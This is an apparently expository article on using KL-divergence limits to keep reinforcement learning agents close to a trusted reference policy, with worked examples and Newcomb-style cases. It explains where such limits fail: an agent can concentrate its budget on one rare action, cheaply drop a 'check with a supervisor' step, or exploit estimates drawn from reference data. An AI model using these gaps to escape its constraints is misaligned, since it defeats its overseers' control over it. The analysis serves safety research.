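# KL-divergence bounds on how far a reinforcement learning agent can deviate from a reference policy

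## Agents, histories, reference policies and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Rewards are hard to write down correctly, and an agent can collect a lot of reward in ways its designers would never have approved. Designers therefore often also require the agent to stay close to behaviour that people already know and, to some degree, trust. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from an informal version of this requirement.

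The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If an agent trains for reward while its KL divergence from a trusted way of behaving stays below some limit, how different can its behaviour become? How often, if at all, could it do something that the people who produced the trusted behaviour would almost never do? The answers depend on exactly what the KL divergence measures.

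### Histories and their probabilities

At each time step, the agent takes an action a and the environment returns an observation o. The history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂… A policy gives the probability of each possible next action after each history. The agent's policy is π, and π(a | h) is the probability that it takes action a after history h. The environment μ covers everything outside the agent, and μ(o | h, a) is the probability that it returns observation o after history h and action a. For a language model, the actions are tokens (the word fragments it writes), and the observations are whatever else enters the transcript, such as a user's reply.

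Textbooks often assume that the policy depends only on a current "state" that summarizes everything relevant about the past. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) drops that assumption because, in the general problem, no summary simpler than the history is sufficient.

A policy and an environment together give every history a probability. The formula, which appears in Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, multiplies the two rules in alternation:

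P(h | π, μ) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …

In the running example, a child asks one parent for career advice, and the parent answers "banker" or "doctor". The two actions are asking the mother (a) and asking the father (b). With two possible observations, there are four possible histories. Let the mother always answer "banker" and the father answer "doctor" with probability 0.8 (these probabilities are invented for illustration).

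We compare the agent with a reference policy, ρ, which some papers call the base policy. Suppose ρ chooses b with probability 0.1 and the agent chooses b with probability 0.5.

| History | Probability under ρ | Probability under π | Ratio, π to ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother, "banker" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Ask mother, "doctor" | 0 | 0 | none |
| Ask father, "doctor" | 0.08 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Ask father, "banker" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 |

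The father's unpredictability changes the probabilities but leaves the ratio at 5 in both of his rows. For the same reason, the divergence between whole histories splits into one term per decision.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, include a reward between 0 and 1 in each observation. They define the return as the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Since every reward is part of an observation, the return is a function of the history, so two policies that produce the same distribution over histories in an environment have the same expected return there.

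### KL divergence in its two directions

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence is the average, weighted by P, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities at each outcome. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

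The formula applies at two scales. Between two policies' next-action distributions after one given history it yields the per-step divergence. Between the distributions over whole histories that two policies produce in the same environment it yields the history divergence. The child makes only one decision, so here the two coincide:

KL(agent || reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats

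Swapping the two policies gives a different number:

KL(reference || agent) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368 nats

The small gap between the two divergences widens as b becomes rarer under the reference. If the agent's probability of b stays at 0.5 and the reference's falls to 0.001, KL(agent || reference) rises to 2.76 nats, and each further tenfold cut adds about 1.15 more. KL(reference || agent) rises only to 0.685 and cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.693). When the reference's probability of b reaches zero, KL(agent || reference) is infinite, because the agent still does b half the time and the logarithm of 0.5/0 is not finite.

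The main attraction of KL(agent || reference) for safety is that, if it is finite, anything impossible under the reference policy stays impossible under the agent, as Cohen and colleagues point out. But the agent can still make very unlikely actions much more likely. In the example, it can raise an action's probability from one in a thousand to one half with a KL divergence of less than 3 nats.

A small KL(agent || reference) does much more to restrain new behaviour than to preserve old behaviour. If the reference asks the father a tenth of the time and the agent never asks him, KL(agent || reference) is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats, while KL(reference || agent) is infinite. If the reference's occasional action were instead "stop and check with a supervisor", an agent could stop doing it altogether with the same small KL(agent || reference).

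Machine-learning papers disagree about which direction of the KL divergence is "forward" and which is "reverse". *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) follows the more common usage and calls KL(agent || reference) "reverse", while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls it "forward". Writing out both arguments avoids the confusion, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) does when it presents the two versions of the training objective together. Throughout, "KL" alone means KL(agent || reference).

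The choice of direction has practical effects. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematical reasoning worked better with KL(agent || reference) than with KL(reference || agent). The suggested explanation is that KL(reference || agent) penalises the agent for giving low probability to anything the reference might produce, which probably keeps its output more varied than is useful for mathematics. Because the experiment covered only one model and one kind of task, it is weak evidence about other settings.

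Training a model to predict data uses the opposite order, KL(data || model). *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the penalty is infinite if the model rules out something that occurs in the data, but that there is no direct penalty for allowing things that never occur in it. There is an indirect penalty, since probability assigned to one outcome is unavailable for others. A model trained to imitate people can therefore leave some probability on actions those people would never take, which matters a good deal when the model later serves as a reference.

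The value of KL depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is symmetric. In the example it is 0.4.

### KL as expected evidence

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced their measure, an average log ratio, while working on discrimination, the statistical problem of telling which of two populations data came from. For an agent and a reference, the corresponding question is which of the two policies is acting.

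Suppose an observer knows both policies but not which one is in control. Seeing b multiplies the odds in favour of the agent by 5, and seeing a multiplies them by 0.56. Statisticians call the logarithms of these factors, 1.609 and −0.588 nats, weights of evidence. When the agent is in control, each action occurs half the time, so the average weight of evidence is 0.511 nats. This average is KL(agent || reference), which measures how much evidence one observed piece of behaviour is expected to give that the agent is in control, when it is.

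*A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how Alan Turing used expected weight of evidence, now called KL divergence, in 1940 and 1941 to judge in advance how informative a codebreaking procedure would be. Turing noted that the expected evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative, which is equivalent to the non-negativity of KL. He named the units "natural ban", which is the modern nat, and "deciban", which is a tenth of a ban in base-10 logarithms, or about 0.23 nats. Good thought a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive directly. The child's single decision supplies a little over 2 decibans, which is perceptible but weak evidence. Ten such independent decisions would supply about 5.1 nats on average, and exactly that much evidence would multiply the odds by roughly 165.

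KL divergence is an average, so it can mislead about individual histories. In the half of cases where the agent asks the mother, the evidence favors the wrong policy. Good reports that the variance of the evidence in Turing's application was disconcertingly large. Low KL means that an observer should expect to learn little about which policy is acting, but an individual history may still look unlike the reference's work.

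Cohen and colleagues interpret their own KL measure the same way, except that they use the sequence of observations for which the expected evidence is largest, rather than averaging over the observations that a particular environment would produce. They do this because they want the two policies to be similar whatever the agent observes.

### Where reference policies come from

Humans are the obvious source of a reference policy. Cohen and colleagues have in mind something like randomly sampled humans, who need to be trusted only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. But computing the KL divergence requires the probability of each action after each history, and nobody can write down those probabilities for a person. In practice, a predictive model trained on examples of human behaviour stands in for the humans, and trust in the humans does not automatically carry over to the model.

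Developers of language models usually start reinforcement learning from an existing model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model, trained to score responses using people's preferences between them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for adding a KL term: a policy that maximises only the learned reward may exploit errors in that reward. The reference is often the language model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses and before any training on reward. *Participation Trophies* notes that developers usually freeze the reference.

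An earlier version of the agent can also serve as a moving reference, which keeps training stable but does not prevent drift. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, describe a family of algorithms in which the reference limits how much the policy changes in each round of training. They add that this need not constrain the final policy. For example, if the child's probability of b rises over three rounds from 0.1 to 0.2, then to 0.35, then to 0.5, the divergence of each version from the one before is 0.044, 0.061 and 0.047 nats. These add up to only 0.15 nats, but the final policy is 0.511 nats from where it started.

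The reference policy is not always one that people trust. Tirumala and colleagues point out that many algorithms use a uniform distribution over actions, so the KL term favours randomness, which helps the agent explore and stops it from settling on one action too early. They propose a "behaviour prior", a policy learned across many related tasks that captures what good solutions have in common, such as ordinary patterns of movement in a simulated robot. Keeping an agent within three nats of its reference policy offers some reassurance if the reference is a careful person, but none if it acts at random.

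### Penalties and limits

There are two ways to hold an agent near its reference. A penalty subtracts the divergence from the objective, at a price of β per nat:

maximise (expected return) − β · KL(agent || reference)

A hard limit leaves the objective alone and rules out every policy whose divergence exceeds a number B:

maximise (expected return) subject to KL(agent || reference) ≤ B

For a single fixed problem, a suitable penalty coefficient β often has the same effect as a given hard limit B, but the two differ when the available reward changes. Suppose that asking the father yields Δ more return than asking the mother. In the solution that Tirumala and colleagues give, the best policy under a penalty multiplies the reference's probability of each action by an exponential of that action's value, then rescales the results to sum to one. This changes the reference's odds of asking the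 father from 1 to 9 into exp(Δ/β) to 9. If Δ is 2.2 times β, the agent asks the father half the time, at a divergence of 0.511 nats. If Δ doubles, the agent asks him nine times in ten, and the divergence rises to 1.76 nats. Under a hard limit of 0.511 nats, the agent asks him half the time in both cases.

The limit also has a weakness. If Δ shrinks to a hundredth of β, the penalised agent barely moves from the reference, but the limited agent still goes all the way to one half. Divergence below the limit carries no penalty, so the limited agent diverges for any advantage, however slight.

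A penalty does imply a limit of sorts, by a short argument. The reference has zero divergence from itself, so its score on the penalised objective is just its expected return. Any policy that scores at least as well must satisfy

KL(agent || reference) ≤ (agent's expected return − reference's expected return) / β

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the divergence cannot exceed 10 nats. But this bound increases with the amount of reward available, so it may be too high to be useful in a long task where rewards accumulate, or in one where the agent finds a strategy that earns unexpectedly high reward.

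Cohen and colleagues first trained a language model with a constant penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started to improve. They switched to a hard limit, designing the policy network so that its divergence from the reference could not exceed a number supplied as input. Each episode had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats, depending on the run, and ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The agent could distribute this budget over the episode in any way.

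## How the divergence between histories splits into per-step terms

A designer can give an agent 10 nats to distribute over an episode only if the divergence between whole histories is a sum of terms, one for each decision. The chain rule for KL divergence, a textbook result in information theory, shows that it is. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proves the rule line by line for a conversational agent, where the environment is the person who replies. The proof below uses the same argument for any agent whose policy depends on the history.

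### The chain rule

Let an episode last n steps, and let hₜ be the history just before action aₜ, so that h₁ is empty. As before, the probability of a complete history h is the product of the policy factors π(aₜ | hₜ) and the environment factors μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ). For the reference, ρ replaces π and the μ factors stay as they are. The history divergence is then

KL(agent || reference) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) ln [P(h | π, μ) / P(h | ρ, μ)]

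Written out in full, the ratio inside the logarithm is

[π(a₁ | h₁) · μ(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · …] / [ρ(a₁ | h₁) · μ(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · …]

Each μ factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the μ factors cancel. **This step requires the same environment rule under both policies.** If the environment treated the agent and the reference differently after the same history and action, some μ factors would remain. Once they have cancelled, the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

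ln [P(h | π, μ) / P(h | ρ, μ)] = Σₜ ln [π(aₜ | hₜ) / ρ(aₜ | hₜ)]

The last step is to take the average one decision at a time. After history hₜ the agent draws its action from π(· | hₜ), so the average of the log ratio over that draw is exactly the per-step divergence at hₜ. Averaging over the histories themselves then gives the chain rule:

KL(agent || reference) = E[ Σₜ KL(π(· | hₜ) || ρ(· | hₜ)) ]

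Here E is the average over histories that the agent produces in μ. The environment's probabilities cancel in the log ratio, but the environment still influences which histories the agent meets, and so how much each per-step divergence counts. The proof does not assume that the steps are independent.

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, use a more general sum with a term for each observation as well as each action. They need the observation terms because their agent does not know which environment it faces, so its predictions can differ from those of an expert built for that environment. When both distributions use the same μ, every observation term is zero.

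The total divergence does not depend on how finely one divides behaviour into actions. Lang and colleagues usually treat a whole reply as one action, but they note that their results also cover a single reply written token by token, where the environment only appends each token to the text. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states that the divergence between the agent's and the reference policy's distributions over complete texts is the expected sum of their token-level divergences, with texts sampled from the agent.

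### A two-step example

Suppose the child now asks for advice twice. The reference asks the father (b) with probability 0.1 each time. On the first ask, the agent chooses him with probability 0.5. After asking the father it always asks him again, and after asking the mother (a) it follows the reference.

The first decision contributes 0.511 nats, as before. At the second decision, the divergence is zero after a. After b, the agent is certain to take an action to which the reference gives probability 0.1, so the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.303 nats. The agent takes b half the time, so the second decision contributes 1.151 nats and the total is 1.662 nats.

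Summing directly over histories gives the same answer. Neither policy here depends on the parents' replies, so the sum reduces to one over the four possible pairs of actions.

| Actions | Probability under ρ | Probability under π | Log ratio | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then a | 0.81 | 0.45 | −0.588 | −0.265 |
| a, then b | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.588 | −0.029 |
| b, then a | 0.09 | 0 | none | 0 |
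| b, then b | 0.01 | 0.50 | 3.912 | 1.956 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 1.662 |

Runs that begin with the mother accumulate 0.511 nats of per-step divergence, and runs that begin with the father accumulate 2.813. The figure of 1.662 nats is the average of the two. To keep every run within budget, and not just the average, a designer would have to allow this agent 2.813 nats.

The table and the chain rule also give two ways to estimate the total from samples of the agent's behaviour. The first is to average the log ratio of each complete history, which is either −0.588 or 3.912 here. The second is to add up the per-step divergences along each history, which gives either 0.511 or 2.813, and average these sums. Both methods have a mean of 1.662, but the per-step sums vary about half as much, so in this example they need fewer samples for the same accuracy. *TeamTR* (2026), which fine-tunes teams of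 language models to work together, uses per-step sums to monitor how far each model moves during training.

The example also shows how training can underestimate the gradient of the KL penalty. If the agent's first probability of b rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the first-step term grows by about 0.022 nats. The second-step term also grows, by about 0.023 nats, because the agent more often reaches the history with the larger divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* describes a popular implementation that adds up the gradients of the token-level divergences along a sampled text. If the program treats the earlier tokens of that text as fixed, it includes the first increase but omits the second, so the penalty's gradient for the agent's first choice is only about half its true size.

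### Whose histories count

The chain rule averages the per-step terms over the agent's histories, and averaging over the reference's histories instead can give a very different total. The reference reaches b after the first step only a tenth of the time, so weighting the same two terms by its visits gives 0.511 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.741 nats, less than half the true total.

KL(reference || agent) is infinite here, not 0.741, because the reference sometimes asks the father and then the mother, which the agent never does. Estimating KL in either direction requires samples from its first argument. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) therefore penalises KL(reference || agent), since its training data come once from a fixed reference. Methods that keep generating new text from the agent more often use KL(agent || reference).

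The understatement is worse when the agent departs from the reference after an action that the reference rarely takes. Suppose the reference takes some first action once in a thousand times, the agent takes it half the time, and the agent's later steps then diverge from the reference by 20 nats. The true total is 2.76 + 10 = 12.76 nats. Weighting the later divergence by how often the reference takes the action, rather than how often the agent does, gives 2.76 + 0.02 = 2.78 nats. With only 100 recorded histories from the reference, there is about a 90% chance that none contains the rare action, in which case an estimate from those histories misses the later divergence entirely.

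In principle, reweighting can correct the error. It multiplies each recorded history's contribution by the history's probability under the agent divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. The environment factors cancel from this ratio too. In the two-step example, a history that begins with b has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5, and 0.1 × 5 × 2.303 gives the correct 1.151 nats. But reweighting cannot account for histories missing from the data, and when the important histories are rare, the estimate depends on a few records with very large weights.

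The reference-weighted total can also overstate the true one. If the agent avoids a situation that the reference often enters, any difference between their policies there adds nothing to the true total but increases the reference-weighted one. Understatement is the greater safety concern, because an agent trained for reward has a reason to steer towards situations where departing from the reference earns more reward.

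*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves a related result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons between responses. DPO enforces its KL regularisation only on the responses in the data. The paper constructs cases in which the reference covers the possible responses poorly and the trained model's KL(agent || reference) has no upper bound. These counterexamples show that DPO cannot guarantee a bound, but not how often large divergences occur in practice. *TeamTR* avoids the problem by sampling from the current policy, which is also the one whose divergence it measures.

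### Averages over observations and the worst case

The history divergence also averages over the environment's observations. An agent might follow the reference exactly, except after one observation that occurs once in a million episodes, when it diverges from the reference by 20 nats. Its history divergence is then 0.00002 nats, even though its behaviour after that observation barely resembles the reference's.

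Cohen and colleagues use the largest divergence over all fixed sequences of observations. Under this measure, the departure counts for its full 20 nats, however unlikely the rare observation is. The measure is practical because it doesn't require knowing the environment's probabilities. But it also counts observations that would never occur, so it can rule out policies that would be harmless in the actual environment.

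The maximum over fixed answer sequences can be smaller than the history divergence, even though the history divergence is an average. Suppose both policies ask either parent first with probability one half. On the second question, the agent departs from the reference, with a divergence of 2.303 nats, if the mother has just answered "banker" or the father has just answered "doctor". Otherwise it follows the reference. If the first answer is fixed as "banker", the agent departs only in runs that began with the mother, so the average divergence is 1.151 nats. Fixing the answer as "doctor" gives the same average, so the maximum is 1.151 nats. But in a family where the mother always answers "banker" and the father always answers "doctor", the agent departs in every run, and the history divergence is 2.303 nats.

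The difference arises because observations in a real environment can depend on the agent's actions, unlike those in a fixed sequence. In any environment where they do not, Cohen and colleagues' measure is an upper bound on the history divergence. Covering environments that respond to actions would require choosing the worst observation separately after each action.

### Total limits, per-step limits and discounting

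A total limit bounds the sum of the per-step divergences KLₜ on average, Σₜ KLₜ ≤ B, while a per-step limit requires KLₜ ≤ δ at each step t after every history. A per-step limit implies a total limit of nδ over n steps, which grows with the length of the episode. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this bound to control the gap between the model that generated a text and the model in training. The divergence before token t is at most (t − 1)δ, so a limit of 0.01 nats per token permits up to 20 nats over a response of 2,000 tokens.

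The bound is tighter if many steps contribute nothing. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) studies a mixture of two language models, a primary model and an intervention model. At each token, the mixture samples from the intervention model if the divergence between the two models' predictions exceeds a threshold ε, and from the primary model otherwise. The mixture differs from the intervention model only at tokens sampled from the primary model, where the divergence is at most ε. Its total divergence from the intervention model is therefore at most ε times the expected number of those tokens.

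A total limit does not imply a useful per-step limit, because an agent can use the whole amount at one step. If the limit is 0.1 nats at each of two steps, an agent can raise an action's probability from 0.1 to about 0.26 at each step. If the limit is instead 0.2 nats in total, the agent can raise that probability to about 0.33 at one step and follow the reference policy at the other. The difference grows with the number of steps. A total of 10 nats over 1,000 steps averages 0.01 nats per step, but an agent could use it all at one step to take an action that had a probability of 1 in 22,000 with certainty. Some training programs report the average per token and others the sum, and *TeamTR* treats the two quantities separately. Cohen and colleagues recommend thinking in terms of the total, based on their experiments with language models.

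If an agent runs indefinitely with a constant positive per-step divergence, its total divergence eventually exceeds any finite limit. At 0.01 nats per step, the total reaches 10 nats after 1,000 steps and 10,000 nats after a million. A finite lifetime limit therefore forces the agent's average per-step divergence towards zero. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent can diverge by 0.01 nats or more on at most 1,000 steps, on average, over its whole life.

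Discounting keeps the sum finite without this requirement. Tirumala and colleagues multiply both the reward and the per-step divergence at step t by γᵗ, counting from t = 0. A constant per-step divergence c then adds up to c/(1 − γ), which is 1 nat for c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. If the episode ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, whatever the agent does, then γᵗ is the probability that step t takes place, so the discounted sum is the ordinary history divergence for such an episode. For an agent that keeps running, the discounted sum barely reflects late behaviour, since with γ = 0.99 a 10-nat departure at step 1,000 adds only about 0.0004 nats.

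### Estimating the total from recorded histories

Running an agent to measure its divergence can be slow, expensive or unsafe. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) work out when existing histories can be used instead. They collect histories from any source, compute the probability that each agent would have given to each recorded action, and estimate the divergence between two agents from the differences in these probabilities. They can add a new agent by computing its probabilities for the same actions, without running it.

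Their method relies on a quadratic approximation. Let Y be the log ratio ln [π(a | h) / ρ(a | h)] at one step. The average of Y under the agent is the per-step divergence, and the average of e⁻ʸ is 1, because multiplying each π(a | h) by e⁻ʸ gives the reference's probabilities, which sum to 1. For small Y, e⁻ʸ is close to 1 − Y + Y²/2, so

KL(π(· | h) || ρ(· | h)) ≈ ½ · (average of Y²)

If Y always lies between −ε and ε, the error is at most ε³/6 and the divergence is at most ε²/2. Suppose the reference's probability of b is 0.1 and the agent's is 0.105. The exact divergence is 0.000137 nats, and the approximation gives 0.000139. Averaging Y² over the reference's actions instead of the agent's changes the approximation to 0.000133, so for policies this close it makes little difference which policy generated the data.

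Extending the approximation to whole histories takes two assumptions:

- At every history that occurs under either agent or in the records, the two policies allow the same actions, with log ratios between −ε and ε.
- The total variation distance between the records' distribution over histories and each agent's own is at most λ.

In the simplest version of the estimate, which adds up the squared log ratios and halves the result, the error is then at most

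ε³ · (agent's average episode length)/6 + λ · (maximum episode length) · ε²/2

plus a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. For example, with episodes of 50 steps, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.25 nats and the error is at most 0.033. With 1,000 independent records, sampling adds at most another 0.012 nats at 95% confidence. The λ term covers the difference between the agent's histories and the recorded ones, and it grows with length because differences between the two sets of histories can affect every step.

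Fujikawa and colleagues mostly use a "centred" version, which first subtracts each agent's average log-probability per action to remove differences in overall confidence. Centring adds a third term to the error bound but gave better estimates in their experiment. They also tried summing the log ratios over a whole history before squaring. The square then includes products of log ratios from different steps, and the error bound grows with the square of the episode length rather than linearly.

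The estimates were tested on eight language models acting in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Each model attempted the same tasks and scored all 7,904 histories from the eight models, so the divergence could be measured directly for all 28 pairs, averaged over the two directions. The centred step-by-step estimate put the pairs in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but its values were too high by a median factor of 7.5. Squaring whole-history sums gave values 74 times too high. The factor for the step-by-step estimate stayed between 7.5 and 7.6 as the number of records rose from 100 to 3,200, so more data did not help. The error came from the approximation, because different language models differ far too much for the first assumption to hold.

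The ranking result also comes from favourable data. The records pooled all eight models' own histories, so an eighth of them always came from the model being assessed. When the records came from only two of the models, with a slightly different scoring method, the rank correlation fell to 0.88. Fujikawa and colleagues state that no estimate of this kind can detect differences in situations that the records don't cover.

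The two-step example violates both assumptions. After b, the agent never asks the mother, while the reference does so nine times in ten, so the log ratio is infinite for most of the actions recorded there. If a researcher's records contained no history beginning with b, the researcher would see only the first step. The quadratic estimate for that step, averaged over the reference's actions, is 0.285 nats, while the agent's true total divergence is 1.662 nats.

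Estimating the divergence from reference data is therefore justified when the agent's policy is still very close to the reference policy, as after a small training update, and the two visit much the same histories. The scores alone do not determine λ, so checking the second condition generally requires running the agent for at least a sample of episodes. The histories from those episodes give an unbiased estimate of the divergence, which makes the approximation unnecessary.

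## Fair environments and environments that respond to the policy itself

The environment's probabilities cancel in the chain rule only if the environment responds to the same history in the same way under both policies. A fair environment meets this condition because it responds to what the agent does, not to its action probabilities or internal workings. In the running example, the environment is still fair if the father grows impatient after several questions, but not if he gives worse advice because he has learned that his child tosses a coin to decide which parent to ask.

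Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment is fair. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) lists predictors, markets, users and institutions as exceptions, because they can form expectations about an agent and act on them.

### What decision theorists mean by "fair"

The word "fair" comes from an argument about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Because the contents are fixed by the time the agent chooses, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, yet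 agents who predictably take one box end up far richer.

Some defenders of taking both boxes say Newcomb's problem is unfair because the predictor rewards irrational people. Their opponents use a different standard of fairness. They say the problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent chooses, not to how it reasons.

On the stricter standard, outcomes may depend only on actions the agent has already taken. Newcomb's problem fails this standard because the predictor acts before the agent does. The definition of a fair environment above uses the stricter standard, the one under which the environment's probabilities cancel.

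Under the looser standard, which Newcomb's problem meets, outcomes can also depend on what the agent would choose or how probable each choice is, but not on how the agent decides.

An environment that reads the agent's source code can fail both. It might give extra reward to any program that uses a particular decision theory, and so treat two agents with identical policies differently.

### The extra term in the chain rule

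To allow for policy-dependence, let μ(o | h, a, π) be the probability of observation o after history h and action a when the agent's policy is π. The log ratio for a complete history is now

ln [P(h | π, μ) / P(h | ρ, μ)] = Σₜ ln [π(aₜ | hₜ) / ρ(aₜ | hₜ)] + Σₜ ln [μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ, π) / μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ, ρ)]

Averaging over the agent's histories, one draw at a time as before, gives

KL(agent || reference) = E[ Σₜ KL(π(· | hₜ) || ρ(· | hₜ)) ] + E[ Σₜ KL(μ(· | hₜ, aₜ, π) || μ(· | hₜ, aₜ, ρ)) ]

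The first sum is the policy term, the only term in the ordinary chain rule. The second is the environment term, the divergence between the environment's responses to the two policies. Neither can be negative, so the policy term is a lower bound on the history divergence. A training program that computes KL from action probabilities measures only the policy term. If the environment is not fair, keeping the policy term under 10 nats puts no upper limit on the history divergence.

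The policy term can be zero while the total is infinite. Suppose a blackmailer always sends a letter to those who would pay, and never to anyone else. The reference would pay and the agent would refuse, but they behave identically in every other situation. The agent never receives a letter, so it never reaches the one decision on which the policies differ, and its policy term is zero. But the reference always receives one, so every history the agent produces has probability zero under the reference, which makes the total infinite. This divergence benefits the agent, but a limit on the policy term would not rule out a harmful one either.

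### A worked Newcomb case

Let the agent take one box with probability 0.49 and the reference with probability 0.51, and let each see the contents of the opaque box after choosing. The policy term is

0.49 ln(0.49/0.51) + 0.51 ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.0008 nats

The environment term depends on how the predictor uses the probability of taking one box, written p. The table compares four rules.

| Predictor's rule | Chance of a full box (agent, reference) | Environment term, nats | Expected winnings (agent, reference) |
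|---|---|---|---|
| Fill half the time, whatever p is | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | $500,510, $500,490 |
| Fill with probability p | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0008 | $490,510, $510,490 |
| Fill if p is at least 0.5, with 1% errors | 0.01, 0.99 | 4.50 | $10,510, $990,490 |
| Fill if p is at least 0.5, no errors | 0, 1 | infinite | $510, $1,000,490 |

Under the last rule the two policies never produce the same observation, so anyone who looks in the box once can tell which one is acting. The agent also loses almost a million dollars by changing its behaviour by two percentage points. If the predictor occasionally makes errors, the divergence is finite but still more than 5,000 times the policy term. If the predictor instead fills the box with probability p, the environment term equals the policy term, so the total is only twice the policy term.

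### How smooth the response must be

The threshold rules cause trouble because an arbitrarily small change in the policy can completely change the response. Nozick's own version of the problem has a similar discontinuity, since his predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. If that rule covers any randomised choice, an agent certain to take one box finds the million and a reference that takes one box 99.9% of the time does not, even though their policy term is only 0.001 nats.

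*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) works mainly with environments that respond continuously to the policy, and argues that many realistic ones do. Even an environment with access to an agent's source code may be unable to extract the exact action probabilities from it, but it can always estimate them by running the code repeatedly and counting the results. A response based on such samples varies continuously with the policy.

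There is also a usable bound when the environment responds only to samples from the policy. Suppose it draws k fresh actions from the policy after some history and bases its response on them. The k samples together have k times the per-step divergence at that history. Processing data cannot increase KL divergence, so the response adds at most that much. The predictor that fills the box with probability p is equivalent to one that draws a single sample. If it instead draws 101 samples and follows the majority, the bound is 0.081 nats and the actual environment term is about 0.051. With 10,001 samples, the predictor is close to a threshold rule, the bound is 8 nats, and the actual term is about 3.6.

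Continuity alone is not enough to keep KL small. Suppose the predictor never fills the box when p is below 0.5, and fills it with probability p − 0.5 otherwise. This response never changes faster than the policy does (a Lipschitz condition). If the agent has p = 0.51 and the reference has p = 0.49, the agent finds a full box one time in a hundred and the reference never does, so the history divergence is infinite. The total variation distance is still small, because the difference concerns a rare event. Keeping KL small as well requires a further condition, such as a minimum probability for every observation under the reference.

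The environment may also sample the policy in situations that the agent never meets, as the blackmailer does, and the policy term gives these no weight. A per-step limit covers them if it holds after every history, including those that never occur. If every per-step divergence is at most δ and the environment draws k samples at each of n steps, the history divergence is at most n(1 + k)δ. With 100 steps, δ = 0.01 and ten samples per step, the bound is 11 nats, compared with 1 nat in a fair environment.

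### Other agents that watch and other agents that inspect

A fair environment can contain other agents, however sophisticated, as long as they react only to actions already in the history. For example, a chess opponent who adapts to the agent's style of play follows a rule that maps past moves to a reply, and that rule is the same whichever policy made the moves. If the opponent instead reads the agent's move probabilities before choosing an opening, the rule takes π as an input and the environment term appears.

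An inspector who can read a policy's probabilities can learn much more than a watcher who sees only its actions. In the Newcomb example, a watcher gains an average of 0.0008 nats of evidence per choice about which of the two policies is acting. It takes about 2,900 independent choices for the expected evidence to reach 2.3 nats, enough to multiply the odds by ten. An inspector knows which policy is acting before its first choice. The ordinary chain rule accounts for everything a watcher can learn from the agent's actions, but not for what an inspector learns by other means.

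Whether a person counts as a watcher or an inspector can depend on where the history begins. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which tend to drive cautiously, and cite reports of human drivers bullying them. If a test randomly assigned a car a careful or an aggressive style each day without telling other drivers, they would treat the car the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving might look clearly better. Once many careful cars are on the road and people know that they rarely take risks, drivers cut them off more often and the careful style works less well. Those drivers are responding to the policy if the history covers one trip, but much of their behaviour is a response to past actions if the history covers every car of that type from its first day on the road.

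Designers can sometimes redraw the line between agent and environment as well, as when they model interruptions as part of the agent.
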